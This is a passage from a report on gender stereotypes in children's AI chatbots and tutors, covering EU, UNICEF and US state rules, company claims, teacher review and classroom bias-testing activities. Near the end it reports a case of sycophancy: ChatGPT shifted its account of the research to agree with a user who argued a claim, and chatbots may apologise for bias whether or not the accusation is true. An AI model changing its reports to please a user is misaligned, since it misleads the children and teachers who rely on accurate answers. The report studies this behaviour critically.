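The distinction makes sense for a law about decisions, since a pupil can ignore a recommendation but not a grade. It fits the evidence on stereotypes less well, because it leaves career suggestions unregulated, and these show some of the clearest gender gaps.

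The treatment of tutors is also open to dispute. The Act covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". A tutor that rates a girl's physics answers as weak and then sets her easier problems seems to do this. The Commission leaves tutors out because they generally don't make final decisions about anyone's education. But a girl who spends a year on easier problems may get a lower final grade, even from a fair examiner. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation.

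Companies also have more time to comply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already on sale by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes. Once the rules apply, companies that break them can be fined. For some systems, the EU's AI Office can also order changes and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover.

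Anyone can still test for bias during the delay. The same regulation lets more companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when this is strictly necessary. A paired-prompt test for gender doesn't need that permission, because it can use invented names and homework.

### UNICEF's principles

UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* covers stereotyped answers more naturally than either set of rules, but it consists of recommendations. The third version, from 2025, has ten for governments and companies, including to ensure "non-discrimination and fairness for children". The 2021 version, as summarised in UNICEF Switzerland and Liechtenstein's *Policy guidance on AI for children*, called for efforts to remove prejudicial bias "that leads to discrimination and exclusion". A joint statement published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2025), applies non-discrimination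 to every stage of an AI system's life.

A company could accept UNICEF's guidance and still disagree about what it requires. A story in which the engineer is a man doesn't exclude any child, and the company may not consider it discrimination if a career list for girls has one fewer technical job than one for boys. UNICEF can't fine companies or order them to change a product, so the guidance matters mainly if governments turn it into rules with specific tests.

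### Chatbot laws in American states

Eleven US states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026). Most of that year's laws on companion chatbots require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Rules for minors include limits on sexual content and simulated romance, and a duty to respond when users mention self-harm. Many of these laws regulate "companion" chatbots, so they may not cover a tutor built only for schoolwork.

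California's SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the law requires companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, remind minors to take breaks and block sexually explicit material. People who suffer an injury can sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). None of these requirements concerns stereotyped answers.

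A second California law, SB 1119, could go further. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and makes companies alert parents to threats of self-harm. According to CalMatters, a Californian news organisation that tracks bills, from July 2027 a company must assess the risks to minors before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and must submit to independent audits. The assessment must include the results of any evaluation of each "covered harm", so whether it must deal with gender stereotypes depends on how the law defines that term. Independent audits are a clear improvement on suppliers' own declarations, but auditors checking compliance will look only for what the law requires.

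New York's chatbot safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that it bans 12 categories of unsafe feature for minors, including pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and holding lewd conversations. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, says that the state's attorney general can sue a developer, which may have to pay damages, shut down the chatbot and destroy data.

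Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (April 2026) describes a Colorado act that requires "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act's main provisions were due to start on 30 June 2026. Like the EU's rules, it concerns high-risk systems, so it would not obviously apply to a chatbot that comments on homework.

States can also use older consumer protection laws. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. A similar case about gender would be easier to bring if a company had promised equal treatment and tests showed otherwise.

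### What companies promise

OpenAI supported SB 1119 and said the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", according to Lecher. The law deals with self-harm and time limits, so supporting it doesn't commit OpenAI to giving girls and boys equal answers. OpenAI's published study of bias linked to users' names is more informative because it gives actual rates.

MagicSchool, which sells to schools, says that it checks for bias. This claim would be much more useful if the company also published how many paired prompts it used, the largest gap it found and which version of the model it tested. The version matters because a supplier can replace the model without changing the product's name or appearance.

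### Reviewing feedback before pupils see it

A teacher who reads AI comments before passing them on can delete a phrase such as "girls like us" or add a point about evidence that the chatbot missed. In *GenAI in science*, published in the Association for Science Education's journal *Primary Science*, Hedlund (2026) advises teachers to try a gender-neutral prompt and edit the answers so that every child gets a good explanation.

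Teacher review is less effective at catching small differences between the comments a chatbot gives girls and boys. Suppose a teacher counts how many comments on pupils' essays ask for more evidence, and about half of them do. With one comment each for 15 girls and 15 boys, the margin of error for the gap between the genders is about 36 percentage points, so the teacher could detect only a very large bias. With 1,000 comments per gender, the margin is about 4 points. Suppliers can easily collect that many comments, so they should test for gender gaps and leave teachers to judge whether each comment suits the essay.

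A teacher who associates maths with boys, as many in Carlana's study did, may approve a lenient comment on a girl's algebra because it sounds right. As a simple precaution, teachers can remove names before submitting the work and restore them only after checking the comments. This also protects pupils' privacy, though handwriting, hobbies and the teacher's memory will still identify some of them.

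The Department for Education expects products for pupils to log prompts and responses, and schools could make better use of these records. With proper safeguards, a supplier could compare the feedback that girls and boys received across many schools. Each school would keep pupils' gender in its own register and never send it to the model, so the comparison wouldn't itself give the model a gender cue.

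### Comparing answers in class

Hedlund also suggests that pupils investigate the bias themselves. She asked ChatGPT several times to explain how a light bulb works "to a girl and then a boy", then reversed the order. The child mentioned first got the longer explanation. All the explanations were scientifically accurate, but those for girls included a necklace of fairy lights and electricity that flows "like a stream of glitter", while those for boys included a robot and a race car.

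Hedlund's examples are memorable, but her test probably exaggerates what happens in ordinary use. Requesting one explanation for a girl and another for a boy is close to asking the model to make them different. She gives no counts, and her claim that chatbots will make material easier for girls and harder for boys is too broad, since Weissburg and colleagues found that some models chose harder texts for girls.

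The class activity is better designed, because pupils enter the question separately for a girl, for a boy and without specifying a gender. They compare the length, detail and story of the answers, discuss whether the answers are fair and write better analogies. They can also add "ensure there is no bias" to the prompt. Hedlund found that this sometimes reduced the bias and sometimes had no effect, as with the instructions that researchers have tested.

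A few changes would make the activity more reliable. Each request should go into a new chat, so that the previous answer can't affect the next one. The teacher should enter the prompts and print the answers, since primary pupils are below the minimum age for most popular chatbots. Hedlund also suggests uploading a piece of work with a name on it. An invented pupil would work as well as a real one for this.

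The class can then learn why one pair of answers proves little. If each of 30 pupils gets a different pair, chance alone would make the girl's answer longer in about 15 pairs. A split of 21 to 9 or wider, in either direction, would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. A class that finds a 16 to 14 split has no good evidence of a difference in length, even if one pair looks outrageous.

Counting stereotypes in a chatbot's answers is also better than asking the chatbot whether it is biased. In *Does language and consequently LLMs amplify gender stereotypes?*, Wössner (2026) asked ChatGPT for research for and against the claim that gendered language strengthens stereotypes. It first gave an equal number of papers on each side, but after Wössner argued for the claim, it answered that most research supported it. Wössner wants educators to teach children about these biases and warns that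 chatbots tend to agree with the user. A pupil who accuses a chatbot of sexism may therefore get an apology whether or not the accusation is true.

Neither Hedlund nor Wössner measured whether such lessons change what pupils believe or how they use chatbots. They may not, since warnings did little to protect people in the political experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. A lesson in which pupils discover a bias for themselves may work better than a warning, but it may teach them to spot only obvious stereotypes, such as glitter and race cars.

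### When the lesson repeats the stereotype

An exercise about stereotypes has to show them to children, some of whom may not have met them before. A seven-year-old girl who has never thought of electricity as a boys' subject might remember that the boys got the robot and forget the discussion that followed. Master and colleagues found that a single sentence saying girls were less interested in a new activity made girls less interested in it.

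The comparison isn't exact, because the researcher in those experiments presented the claim as true, whereas a teacher would present it as the chatbot's mistake. But Chestnut and Markman's results for "girls do as well as boys" show that a well-meant statement can still convey a stereotype.

The wording of the discussion therefore matters. Hedlund's activity includes the question of whether girls' answers are "more about home or stories", which invites pupils to talk about girls in general. A teacher could instead ask about two invented children and a computer program: "Why did the chatbot give Emma a necklace and Jack a robot, when it knew only their names?" Teachers should also avoid making a game of guessing which answer was for a girl, since pupils can win only by applying the stereotype.

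The necklace explanation isn't bad in itself, and some girls and some boys will prefer it to the robot one. A girl who likes it shouldn't leave the lesson feeling foolish. Pupils could read every version without labels and choose the one that helped them most before the teacher reveals how the chatbot assigned the versions. This would show them that the chatbot unfairly chose for children who could have chosen for themselves.

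For pupils under about nine, it is probably better to skip the comparison and give everyone varied examples. Older pupils are more likely to know the stereotypes already and to use chatbots on their own, so they risk less from the exercise and benefit more. Researchers could check this by randomly assigning classes to the comparison or to a lesson on chatbot errors that doesn't mention gender. A week later, they could measure the pupils' stereotypes and test whether the pupils notice a skewed list of careers.

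### Whether young children should use chatbots at all

Some people would rather keep children away from chatbots until companies can show that the chatbots are safe. The best-known attempt was a bill in the California Legislature, *AB 1064* (2025), which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm. The California Assembly Democratic Caucus' *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* argues that AI has entered children's lives before anyone understands the risks, and that companies developed it for profit rather than for children's well-being.

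Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he was concerned that its broad restrictions could amount to a ban for minors. A year later he signed SB 1119, which lets children keep using chatbots under tighter rules. English policy takes a similar approach. The minister Bailey (2026), in *Primary Education*, says that schools should carefully weigh the benefits and risks of any use of AI by pupils. The Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports that the California laws signed in September 2026 also let families opt out of school laptops.

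The case for restricting chatbots is stronger for younger children. A seven-year-old is more likely than a teenager to defer to a chatbot, and less able to notice what is missing from an answer. Young children also have little need for a general chatbot when a teacher can use one to prepare a lesson and check the result first. If companies could sell to children only after passing a test, they would have a strong reason to take the test seriously.

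Supporters of supervised use reply that many children already use chatbots, including about a third of American 9-year-olds. A ban in school wouldn't stop a child from using a parent's phone, where no teacher would see the answers. UNICEF also points to benefits, such as better support for learning and easier access for children with disabilities. Even a slightly biased tutor could help a girl whose maths teacher expects little of her.

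The two sides disagree partly about what children would do if they were kept away from chatbots. A child who would otherwise read with a parent or get help from a good teacher loses little by not using one. If the alternative is no help, or secret use of an untested product, supervised use looks much better. The child's age and the product's quality matter more than a general position for or against AI.

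Gender stereotypes alone are a weak argument for a ban, because the measured differences are mostly small and children also meet stereotypes in books, in classrooms and at home. Self-harm and sexual content are much stronger grounds for restricting access. For children under about nine, the most sensible arrangement is for an adult to use the chatbot and choose what to pass on. Older children can reasonably use a school product themselves if its supplier has published paired tests and a teacher can see the conversations.
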